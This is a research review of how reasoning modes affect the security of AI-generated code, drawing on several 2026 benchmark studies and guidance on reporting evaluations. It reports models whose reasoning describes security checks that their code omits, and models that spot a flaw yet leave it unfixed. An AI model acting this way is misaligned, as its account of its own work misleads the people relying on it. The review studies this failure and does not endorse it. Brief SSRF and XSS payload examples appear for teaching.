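A short search found no test that ran the same model weights with thinking on and off and checked the generated C or C++ code with sanitizers, though one may exist. The search did not cover unsafe Rust, code in which the programmer can bypass the compiler's memory checks. It is therefore unknown how much thinking changes the memory safety of a given model's code.

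None of the same-weights tests described so far used C or C++. Huang and colleagues used Python and ran no security tests. The benchmark by Rawal and colleagues covers six languages, including Rust, but its Rust tasks are web applications.

Three existing benchmarks include suitable tasks. SecRepoBench has 318 tasks. CWEval has 31 in C and 21 in C++, according to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 98 tasks based on Alibaba's industrial code, some in C, with inputs that test both functionality and security.

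SecRepoBench is large enough to detect a moderate effect. If a fifth of its tasks had different results with thinking on and off, the two scores would have to differ by about 18 tasks, or nearly six percentage points, to be statistically significant in a single run. Averaging several runs would reduce random variation and make smaller effects detectable. With 52 C and C++ tasks, CWEval could detect only a much larger difference in one run, but researchers can easily collect many answers to each task, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did.

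## What models think about when they write insecure code

A model can reason at length about a function without considering how someone might attack it. In a 2026 study of six reasoning models, two thirds of the insecure programs came from reasoning traces that contained no word such as "secure" or "vulnerable". In other cases the model identified the danger and still wrote vulnerable code. Longer thinking gives models more room to look for flaws, but they often use it to get the function to work.

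### BaxBench's finding on reasoning models

In BaxBench's first tests, in 2025, attacks succeeded on average against about half of the working web applications each model wrote. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models in those tests wrote vulnerable code about as often as other models, but avoided vulnerabilities effectively when told to write secure code. It concludes that reasoning models have security knowledge they don't use unless asked. Four of the six researchers behind *SecPI* also helped build BaxBench.

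Later results slightly favor thinking. A somewhat larger share of working code was secure for reasoning models on SecRepoBench, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on in MT-Sec's single prompts. But although OpenAI's reasoning models did well in late 2025, Veracode found no meaningful improvement in new models from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and xAI, some of which also reason.

Later tests give weaker support to the claim that reasoning models do much better when told to write secure code. Wang and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder to the prompts of four reasoning models. On CWEval, the share of working code that was secure rose by 7 to 9 points for three of the models and fell slightly for the fourth. On BaxBench, that share rose for all four, but secure-pass@1 changed by at most half a point.

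More specific advice helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When Rawal and colleagues added a description of the likely vulnerability and its remedy to MT-Sec's single prompts, secure-pass@1 rose by 5.1 points for o4-mini, 4.7 for o3 and 5.7 for GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace.

### How often traces mention security

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the full traces of six open-weight models on 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, in Python, JavaScript, Java, C and C++. Depending on the model, 13.2% to 35.6% of working programs failed the security tests on CWEval, and 42.6% to 61.3% failed them on SecCodeBench.

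The researchers also searched each trace for words containing "secur" or "vulnerab". The totals in this table are calculated from the percentages they report for each model.

| | CWEval | SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs, six models | 528 | 360 |
| Insecure, all working programs | 25% | 54% |
| Insecure, trace mentions security | 19% (36 of 194) | 45% (72 of 159) |
| Insecure, trace does not mention it | 28% (95 of 334) | 60% (121 of 201) |

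Models wrote insecure programs less often when they had mentioned security, but the difference was modest and varied by model. On CWEval, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 2 insecure programs out of 37 after mentioning security and 10 out of 54 otherwise. On SecCodeBench, 61% of MiniMax-M3's working programs were insecure whether or not it had mentioned security.

These figures do not show that mentioning security made the code safer, because the tasks that prompt a mention of security may also be easier to solve safely. The word search is also crude, since a model may write about escaping user input or checking an array index without using either word. More than half of the secure programs (319 of 564) came from traces with neither word, so the absence of these words is a poor guide to whether any single program is secure.

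Han and colleagues did not run the models with thinking off, so their results show what reasoning models do but not how much thinking changes the outcome.

### What happens after the draft

The models usually wrote their final code well before the trace ended. On average, between 52% and almost 100% of the lines in the final program had already appeared word for word in a code block in the trace. The block that best matched the final program ended 45% to 89% of the way through the trace, which left the model an average of 203 to 6,028 tokens to find and fix a flaw.

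One of the CWEval tasks shows how this review can fail. The function builds a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. With the domain `example.com` and the prefix `shop`, it should return `https://shop.example.com`. If an attacker supplies `evil.com#` as the prefix, a careless function returns this address:

```text
https://evil.com#.example.com
```

Software that opens the address ignores everything from the `#` onward when it chooses which server to contact, so the request goes to `evil.com`. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. Early in its trace, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but the check it then drafted rejected only slashes and empty text. It reviewed the draft, concluded that the check was sufficient and submitted the code unchanged.

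Models fix some flaws unaided. Han and colleagues ran static analysis rules on the drafts in the reasoning traces. The rules flagged drafts of 70 programs that ended up secure, and a manual check found that 45 of these drafts had a real flaw, which the model later repaired. The rules also flagged drafts of 299 programs that remained insecure. On these figures, models repaired about one flawed draft in eight. The true rate may be higher, because the rules may miss flaws that models usually fix before answering. The researchers based the rules on the models' own output on these tasks.

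DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 25 of the 45 repairs. It also averaged more than 5,000 tokens after its draft, while no other model averaged more than about 1,800. A longer review may therefore catch more flaws, but DeepSeek's code was not the safest. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote only about 220 to 250 tokens after its draft, and a smaller share of its code was insecure on both benchmarks.

### Asking for a review and naming the flaw

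Han and colleagues then tried to improve the review. They took the tasks on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Gemma-4-26B-A4B had written insecure code at least once in five attempts. In a new prompt, they told the model that its code would run in production under strict security requirements, and that it should re-read its draft and fix any weakness.

| | Correct and secure, normal prompt | Correct and secure, review prompt | Correct but insecure, review prompt |
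|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CWEval | 14.4% | 66.2% | 22.6% |
| Qwen, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 57.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemma, CWEval | 4.5% | 63.9% | 29.7% |
| Gemma, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 55.5% | 27.7% |

This is good evidence that the models were capable of avoiding many of the flaws. The normal-prompt figures are somewhat too low because the researchers apparently used the same runs to select the tasks, but that could explain only a small part of the gains. The models had written insecure code in 79% to 92% of their attempts at these tasks, so most of the failures were not due to chance.

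The researchers read the reasoning traces for all 187 programs that worked but were insecure under the review prompt. In 72% of them, the model had identified the vulnerability. Sometimes it added no protection, reasoning that the user had not asked for any or that another part of the system should provide it. Sometimes it added incomplete protection, such as code that blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects, which an attacker can use to reach those addresses. In the other 28%, the model reviewed unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

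The *SecReason* system interrupts the model when a rule detects a flaw in the draft. It inserts a warning into the trace with the type of flaw, the offending code and a suggested fix, and the model continues from there. With these warnings, 72.8% to 98.1% of the programs were correct and secure. Leaving out the suggested fix lowered the rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, so the models needed help fixing flaws as well as finding them.

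These rates depend on rules written for the same tasks used in the test. When the researchers built rules from half the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs on that half and 7% on the other half. With the standard rules of Semgrep, a static analysis tool, only 28% of Qwen's programs and 23% of Gemma's were both correct and secure, but that was still about two to three times the rate without warnings.

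### The greeting-message example

*SecPI* trains a model to look for flaws without being asked. Its main example is a function that returns a welcome message for display on a web page. A simple Python version might look like this:

```python
def welcome(name):
    return "Welcome, " + name + "!"
```

The result is correct for an ordinary name. But if the name is `<script>alert(1)</script>`, the browser runs the script. This is cross-site scripting, and an attacker could use it to run something more harmful. The safe version replaces `name` with `html.escape(name)`, which turns `<` into `&lt;` and escapes the other special characters similarly, so the browser displays the text instead of running it.

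Wang and colleagues gave the task to QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Writing in C, it reserved exactly the right amount of memory for the greeting but inserted the name unchanged. Its reasoning trace did not mention web pages or escaping. When the prompt included a reminder to write secure code, its reasoning did cover security, but its only measure was to remove spaces from around the name, which does not prevent any attack.

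After training, the model again began with the size of the memory buffer. It then re-read the task, identified a risk of cross-site scripting because the message would appear in a web page, and escaped all five special characters. Escaping makes the text longer, which in C could have caused a buffer overflow. The model avoided this by calculating the new length before reserving memory.

In two other examples, the untrained model's reasoning also covered problems that could occur in normal use but not what an attacker might do. When it wrote a C function to read a file, its reasoning covered memory but not a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. When it wrote a logging service, its reasoning covered simultaneous requests but not a message containing line breaks, which would let a user forge log entries.

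### Training on security-minded traces

To create the training data, Wang and colleagues selected 1,327 Python problems whose solutions could plausibly contain a security flaw. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 to solve each one by listing possible types of flaw, writing working code and then making sure the code contained none of them. They trained the other models on R1's traces and answers but left out the security instructions, so that the models would learn to reason this way by default. Creating the data and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

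The table shows QwQ 32B's results on CWEval and, in the last row, its score on LiveCodeBench's ordinary contest problems. Pass@1 is calculated by dividing secure-pass@1 by the secure share. The word counts are based on lists of general security terms and terms for the specific flaw in each task.

| | Normal prompt | Security reminder | Structured prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with any security term | 45.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
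| Flaws with a matching term in the trace | 14.5% | 21.7% | 39.5% | 51.8% |
| Secure share of working code | 57.5% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| pass@1 | 84% | 82% | 78% | 71% |
| secure-pass@1 | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 52.6% |

The reminder made QwQ mention security more often but rarely helped it find the flaw that mattered. Training had a much larger effect. Out of 100 tasks, the number of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 36 to 9, though the number that worked at all also fell, from about 84 to 71. The other three models that Wang and colleagues trained showed the same trade-off: secure-pass@1 rose by 7 to 8 points and pass@1 fell by 5 to 11.

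The structured prompt alone produced most of QwQ's gain in secure-pass@1. With it, the untrained model scored 60.7%, within 1.5 points of the trained model, and its LiveCodeBench score did not change. The advantage of training is that users don't have to ask for security.

Two further experiments suggest that the models learned to search for flaws more than they learned facts about particular flaws. Training on the same kind of security-minded traces still raised secure-pass@1 by 7.6 points when the problems were ordinary library-based ones with no obvious security risk. R1's traces were also worse training material when the prompt listed the flaws to avoid, because R1 accepted the list and didn't search for flaws itself.

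The researchers also trained QwQ only on problems involving injection and related flaws, then tested it on memory-safety tasks. The abstract reports a gain of 9.9 points in secure-pass@1, but the results table reports 8.9. The table also lists a secure-pass@1 of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3%, which must be an error because secure-pass@1 cannot exceed the secure share.

Swapping those two values but not the gains gives plausible results. Secure-pass@1 would then have risen from 42.4% to 51.3% and the secure share from 47.3% to 73.3%, while pass@1 fell from about 90% to 70%, much like the fall on the full benchmark. If the gains were swapped too, pass@1 would have risen from 39% to 70%, which fits none of the other results. The gain in secure-pass@1 was therefore probably 8.9 points, and 9.9 is likely a misprint.

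Either figure suggests that learning to look for one kind of flaw can help with another. But the memory-safety group is broad and includes infinite loops and excessive memory requests as well as out-of-bounds access.

### What security reminders cost

Security reminders can make a model worse at ordinary programming. On LiveCodeBench, the one-sentence reminder lowered o4-mini's score from 73.1% to 69.0% and o3's from 59.4% to 52.3%. (The text of *SecPI* gives o3's loss as 6.2 points, but the scores in its table differ by 7.1.)

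The published percentages all fit a test of 342 problems, so o4-mini solved 14 fewer with the reminder and o3 solved 24 fewer. Each model answered each problem once. In a McNemar test, o3's loss would be significant unless at least about 40% of the problems had changed between pass and fail. For o4-mini the threshold is about 13%, so its loss could be chance. Without the reminder, o3 scored no higher than QwQ 32B, which is odd. Some of o3's answers may have failed for reasons unrelated to programming ability, such as their format.

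The reminder lowered the scores of three of the four open-weight models by 1.5 to 5.8 points and raised the fourth model's score by 1.2. The structured prompt did less harm, with changes between −3.5 and +0.9 points. It also included an instruction to keep the code working, which may have helped.

A contest program has no attacker, so extra protection cannot improve its score and may break it. On tasks with real security risks, a security reminder can do more good than harm, but it still breaks some programs. With Han and colleagues' review prompt, the share of programs that did not work rose from 9.2% to 24.1% for Qwen on SecCodeBench and from 2.3% to 16.8% for Gemma.

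Han and colleagues examined 110 failed programs from the warning experiment, all written after specific warnings. In 58, the model had called library functions that did not exist in the installed version or had used them wrongly. In 31, the protective code had a logic error or rejected legitimate input. In another 12, the model reached the token limit before answering.

Repeating security advice can also make the generated code worse. In MT-Sec's expansion conversations, o4-mini's secure-pass@1 was 35.5% when only the last prompt included the advice and 32.3% when every prompt did. In one conversation with repeated advice, the model revised code that was already correct and broke it.

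### A trace that separated two requirements

Thinking can also help a model follow a security requirement the user has stated. In one MT-Sec conversation, the user asks for a function that signs messages with SHA-256, a secure hash algorithm. The user then asks for a version that accepts the name of any algorithm and raises an error if the algorithm is unsupported or insecure. These are separate conditions because some algorithms, such as MD5, are widely supported but no longer secure.

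With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that checked only whether the algorithm was on a list of supported ones. The list included insecure algorithms, so the function accepted them. With thinking on, the model started with the same kind of list, including MD5 and SHA-1. Its reasoning then returned to the user's wording, identified the separate condition about insecure algorithms, and added a second list of algorithms to reject. This code passed every test.

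Both runs used the same weights and conversation, but this is one example, which Rawal and colleagues chose to illustrate a success. They suggest that planning helped the model reconcile the requirements, but they call this speculation. The user had also stated the security rule, so the model only had to notice that it was a separate rule, whereas in the greeting task it had to work out for itself that the name could contain an attack.

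### Reasoning that the code does not follow

Small models often describe a protection that their code lacks. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four code models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from public software requirements. The models had to explain their approach in three to six steps before writing each function. One prompt asked only for C++ code, and the other asked for secure and defensive code.

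| | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about core security topics | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions containing a recognized check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Functions whose reasoning mentions a check but whose code has none recognized | 66.5% | 50.1% |

The last row covers only functions whose reasoning mentions a check. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning included a plan to use existing libraries to parse the page and search for harmful content. The function it wrote contained only comments and a line that returned true, so it would accept any page.

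The percentages are approximate because the software recognized checks by patterns in the code, such as a comparison of sizes or a test for an empty value. It could miss a check written another way or count one unrelated to the reasoning, and the researchers did not verify this measure by hand. The explanations were part of the requested answer, not traces from a thinking mode. One of the models, DeepCoder, did write such traces, but Mahmud and colleagues did not analyze them. Larger models may follow their own reasoning more closely, but they can fail in the same way, since some programs remained insecure under *SecReason*'s review prompt.

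### Whether the trace determines the code

A trace is text the model generates, and it may omit what led to the code. A model can use a safe database query by default without mentioning injection. It can also give a reason for leaving out a check when that reason had no influence on the code. Han and colleagues report that a model declined to add protection because the user had not requested it. This is the reason stated in the trace, and they list their reliance on stated reasons as a limitation.

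The warning experiment provides stronger evidence because it changes the reasoning trace and measures the effect. The same models wrote secure code far more often on the same tasks with a warning in their reasoning, so text in a trace can influence the final program. This result does not prove that a missing thought caused any particular flaw in an ordinary run.

*SecPI* similarly leaves open whether the security reasoning itself makes the code safer. Training changed the weights as well as the traces, so the model might write safer code even without that reasoning. Researchers could test this by running the trained model with an empty trace. They could also give its traces to the original QwQ and see whether the code improves, much as Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B other models' traces on ordinary Python tasks.

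Outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading closed models. Han and colleagues excluded GPT and Gemini because their developers do not release the full traces, so little is known about those models' reasoning before they write insecure code.

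## What an evaluation should report about the thinking setting

A benchmark score describes a model in one particular configuration. If an evaluator leaves out the thinking setting, readers cannot repeat the test or tell whether a low score comes from the model or from the setting. Since July 2026, official guidance has recommended that evaluators report the setting. Researchers who test the security of generated code still differ widely in how much they disclose, and one widely used benchmark mislabels several models.

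### How the setting changes a ranking

Qwen3-32B's rank among similar models depends on whether thinking is on. Huang and colleagues ran it in both modes and compared it with three models that always reason. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Thinking | MBPP Pro | HumanEval Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | On | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Always on | 68.8% | 76.0% to 77.1% |
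| Qwen3-32B | Off | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Always on | 67.5% | 77.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Always on | 65.7% | 76.0% |

On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B ranks first of the four models when thinking is on and second, behind R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, when it is off. On HumanEval Pro, it is level with the other three when thinking is on and last by about five points when it is off.

The change on MBPP Pro is well within the noise. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B differs from Qwen3-32B in either mode by 0.7 points, which is fewer than three of the 374 tasks. The true difference between Qwen3-32B's two modes could be zero. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, because a different set of 374 similar exercises would typically move a score near 69% by about 2.4 points, though part of that movement would be the same for all the models.

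On HumanEval Pro, the gap between Qwen3-32B's two modes exceeds the variation between runs. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B trails the other models by 4.9 to 6.0 points (8 to 10 tasks), which is similar to the gap between its modes. Huang and colleagues published no significance test for those differences between models. With thinking on, all four models are within 1.1 points of each other, or about two tasks, so their order means little.

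If a leaderboard listed Qwen3-32B with thinking off and didn't say so, the model would look clearly worse than three models it can match with thinking on. Cost also matters to the comparison. On MBPP Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote a median of 1,539 tokens of reasoning per task and scored 0.7 points higher than Qwen3-32B did with no reasoning trace. A developer who pays by the token might reasonably choose Qwen3-32B despite its lower score.

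### What three security benchmarks disclose

SecRepoBench, CASE-Bench and A.S.E all use code from real projects, but the researchers behind them describe their settings in different detail.

| | SecRepoBench | CASE-Bench | A.S.E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking setting | Medium effort for OpenAI's reasoning models, 8,000 additional tokens for others | "Providers' default settings" | "Fast" or "slow" |
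| Output cap | 3,072 tokens | Not stated | 64,000 tokens |
| Temperature | 0 without reasoning, default with it | 0.2 without reasoning, default with it | Not stated |
| Runs per task | Apparently one | Three | Three |
| Functional tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security tests | Known crashing input | Working exploit | Static analysis |

Shen and colleagues give the most useful description of the thinking setting, because another researcher could choose the same effort level or budget. Their results table is less clear. It marks each model as a reasoning model or not, but for a hybrid model such as Claude Sonnet 4, it should show whether thinking was on in that run. The table also lists one model as "GPT-4o New", which does not identify a version.

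Yu and colleagues report using "providers' default settings" for the six models they tested, so readers have to find out what the defaults were. One of the models was GPT-5.4. OpenAI's default was no reasoning for GPT-5.1 and medium effort for GPT-5.5, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether GPT-5.4 reasoned. This matters little for the study's main question, how the choice of project code affects security, because each model kept the same settings throughout. But it makes it harder to compare the six models or repeat the study after a default has changed.

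Lian and colleagues identify many models by date, as in "Claude-3.7-Sonnet-20250219", which is more exact than the names in SecRepoBench. But they don't report a thinking budget, so a model marked "slow" could have used a few hundred reasoning tokens or tens of thousands.

### Labelling errors in A.S.E

Some of the "fast" labels are also wrong or doubtful. Lian and colleagues mark Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Grok 3 mini and Codex-mini as fast. According to Google's documentation, users cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI offered Grok 4 only as a reasoning model, and Grok 3 mini also reasons before it answers. OpenAI built Codex-mini from o4-mini, which Lian and colleagues mark as slow in the same table.

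These errors do not affect the comparison of Claude with and without thinking. They have little effect on a comparison of all the fast models with all the slow ones: moving the four models to the slow group widens the gap between the groups' average security scores by only about one point. The greater risk is that they could mislead a reader who looks up a single model. For example, a reader could take Grok 4's security score of 29.53 as its score without thinking, when it is its score with thinking.

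A second error concerns model size. According to the paper's text, security in the Qwen3 "Instruct" series rises with size from 33.57 to 45.46 to 48.03, but 33.57 is the score for the Thinking version of the smallest model.

| Qwen3 size | Security, Instruct | Security, Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 32.08 | 33.57 |
| 30B | 45.46 | 31.85 |
| 235B | 48.03 | 24.51 |

With the correct score, the Instruct trend is slightly steeper, so the conclusion about that series still holds. But the trend reverses for the Thinking versions, where larger models score lower. An evaluator who tested only the Thinking versions could have concluded that larger models write less secure code. The paper also says the Instruct versions score substantially higher than the Thinking ones, but in the 4B pair the Thinking version has both the higher security score and the higher overall score (39.93 against 39.05).

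### Official guidance and company practice

The clearest official instruction is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute, its British member, announced the document in July as the network's first guidance on best practice, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

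Under the guidance, evaluators should report reasoning effort alongside their results and choose a level that fits the purpose of the test. Measuring the most a model can do may require high effort, and different prompts and settings for different models. To predict everyday performance, evaluators should stay close to the conditions users will meet. In both cases, the scoring method should be the same for every model.

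Evaluators should also choose settings on different tasks from those they use for the final score. Otherwise, someone who tries four effort levels and publishes the best result will benefit from luck. In Sonar's test of GPT-5, for example, low effort produced the fewest vulnerabilities, but the counts were so small that a different level might do best on another set of tasks.

The document only partly covers tests of secure coding. It mainly concerns capability (what a model can do) and excludes tests of propensity (what a model tends to do). When a prompt does not mention security, as in SecRepoBench, the result depends on both, because the model must be able to prevent a flaw and must do so without being asked. The guidance also leaves most questions about coding agents to other documents.

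The network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary, and following them is voluntary. NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the draft treats reasoning effort as a matter of cost control, since more of it can raise scores. The draft also asks for confidence intervals or standard errors.

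Canada's advice is less specific about thinking. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to report the model version and any settings that could change the result. It gives temperature and prompts as examples, so an evaluator could report every item named and still omit the thinking setting.

Among companies that publish rankings, Sonar names the effort level for several of the models it tests, while Veracode does not state the levels behind its security scores.

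### What to report, and why

The following list combines the official advice with the problems that have come up in tests of generated code.

- **The exact versions of the model and the benchmark.** Lian and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet an overall score of 52.79 in their introduction and 63.01 in their results table, perhaps because the benchmark changed in between. For open-weight models, the report should also name the company that ran the model and any compression of the weights, because both can change the results.
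- **The control and its value.** "Thinking on" is enough for a simple switch, but a graded control needs the level, even when it is the default. If the model decides for itself when to think, the report should give the share of tasks on which it did.
- **The thinking budget and the output cap.** Readers need to know whether the cap includes the reasoning trace. In NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, the manual for a testing tool, evaluators are advised to raise the cap significantly for these models.
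- **The number of answers cut short, and how they were scored.** Yu and colleagues do this well for coding agents. Between 5% and 11% of the agents' runs hit a limit on steps or cost, and leaving those runs out changed the share of correct and secure results by at most 0.7 points.
- **The temperature and other sampling settings.** NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.8 for Phi-4 Reasoning, so a single value may not suit every model. Even at a temperature of 0, results can vary because of how the provider groups requests.
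- **The number of runs, with a margin of error.** One run cannot show how much of a gap comes from chance. When two settings share the same tasks, the most useful margin is the one for the difference between them.
- **Tokens and cost.** A gain of one point may be worth a few hundred tokens per task but not several thousand. Token counts also reveal whether a model with thinking on actually did much thinking.
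- **Both correctness and security.** In CASE-Bench, one way of choosing project code for the prompt raised the share of programs that worked from 56.9% to 65.1%. About 72% of that gain consisted of programs that the exploit could break.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not rule out a real difference between two scores when both come from the same tasks. Hard tasks lower both scores together, so the difference is more stable than either score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 may be no better, because the intervals overlap. On HumanEval Pro, the intervals for Qwen3-32B would also overlap, at roughly 64% to 78% with thinking off and 70% to 83% with it on, but the model did better with thinking on in all five runs.

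Tasks from the same project can also resemble each other, which makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. Yu and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their intervals over 51 projects rather than 145 tasks. They also decided before the analysis that differences below 3 points were too small to matter in practice. NIST has published a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks.

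Evaluators should keep the full outputs too, so that if a reader suspects a formatting fault or a token limit caused the failures, someone can check without rerunning the models. Security researchers may have good reasons to withhold exploits or test questions, but those reasons rarely justify withholding the thinking setting.

### The list filled in for Qwen3-32B

Huang and colleagues disclose enough to complete most of the list for their HumanEval Pro result.

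| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B, compressed to 4 bits | Same |
| Where it ran | vLLM software on one A100 graphics processor | Same |
| Control | Official switch, off | Official switch, on |
| Thinking budget | None needed | None stated |
| Token cap | 32,768 for prompt, trace and answer | Same |
| Answers cut short | Not reported | Scored as failures, number not reported |
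| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Same |
| Tasks and runs | 164 tasks, five runs | Same |
| Median trace | 0 tokens | 3,318 tokens |
| Cost | Not reported | Not reported |
| pass@1 | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| Difference | | +5.4 points (2.3 to 8.5) |
| Security | Not tested | Not tested |

Top-p, a second sampling setting, excludes the least likely tokens. The missing count of cut-off answers is probably not a serious problem here, because the cap is almost ten times the median trace length. The missing security result matters more, because a developer cannot tell from this table whether thinking makes the code safer.

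### Objections to reporting more

Evaluators have good reason to test the default thinking setting, because it is what most users get, but a model may have more than one default. Claude Opus 5, for example, thinks by default when called directly, but not in the older release of Claude Code that Liu and Han tested. Even an evaluator who tests only the default should therefore report its value, which product or service supplied it and when the test took place.

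Evaluators can report the thinking setting for closed models even though providers hide the reasoning, and responses from OpenAI and Anthropic still show whether the model reasoned. Providers can also change the defaults, which makes it more necessary to record the setting, since a reader a year later may find only the new default in the developer's documentation. Setting the level explicitly in every request avoids most of this problem. A provider could still change how much a model reasons at the same level, but evaluators could detect that by recording token counts.

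Cost is the most practical objection to testing a second setting, especially for small research groups. The added cost depends on which setting the evaluator already planned to run. Sonar paid $189 to run GPT-5 at high effort and $22 at minimal effort. Adding the minimal run to the high one would raise the bill by 12%, while adding the high run to the minimal one would make the total more than nine times as large.

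A comparison of thinking settings can also cover only part of a study. Yu and colleagues spent $38,000 on about 100,000 pieces of generated code and agent runs, an average of 38 cents each. Rerunning one of their models with a different thinking setting, three times on each of the 145 tasks and with one kind of project code in the prompt, would take 435 attempts and cost about $165 at that average. The actual cost would depend on the model and how much it reasons, but it would be a small part of the budget.

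### When one setting is enough

Testing one setting is enough when a company wants to know how a product will perform at the setting it has already chosen, such as medium effort for its coding assistant. It is also enough for a study that keeps thinking fixed and varies something else, as Yu and colleagues did with project code. Their results show which code helped at the settings they used, though the benefit might be larger or smaller at others.

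An evaluator cannot turn thinking off in models that always think. Testing such a model at a single effort level is enough to describe it, but not to show what thinking contributes.

Evaluators need to test both thinking settings if they claim that thinking makes code better or worse, or recommend turning it on or off. Testing both is also worthwhile when a hybrid model's rank could change with the setting, as Qwen3-32B's does on HumanEval Pro. Evaluators who can run only a sample of tasks should choose it before seeing any results and run every task in it with both settings.
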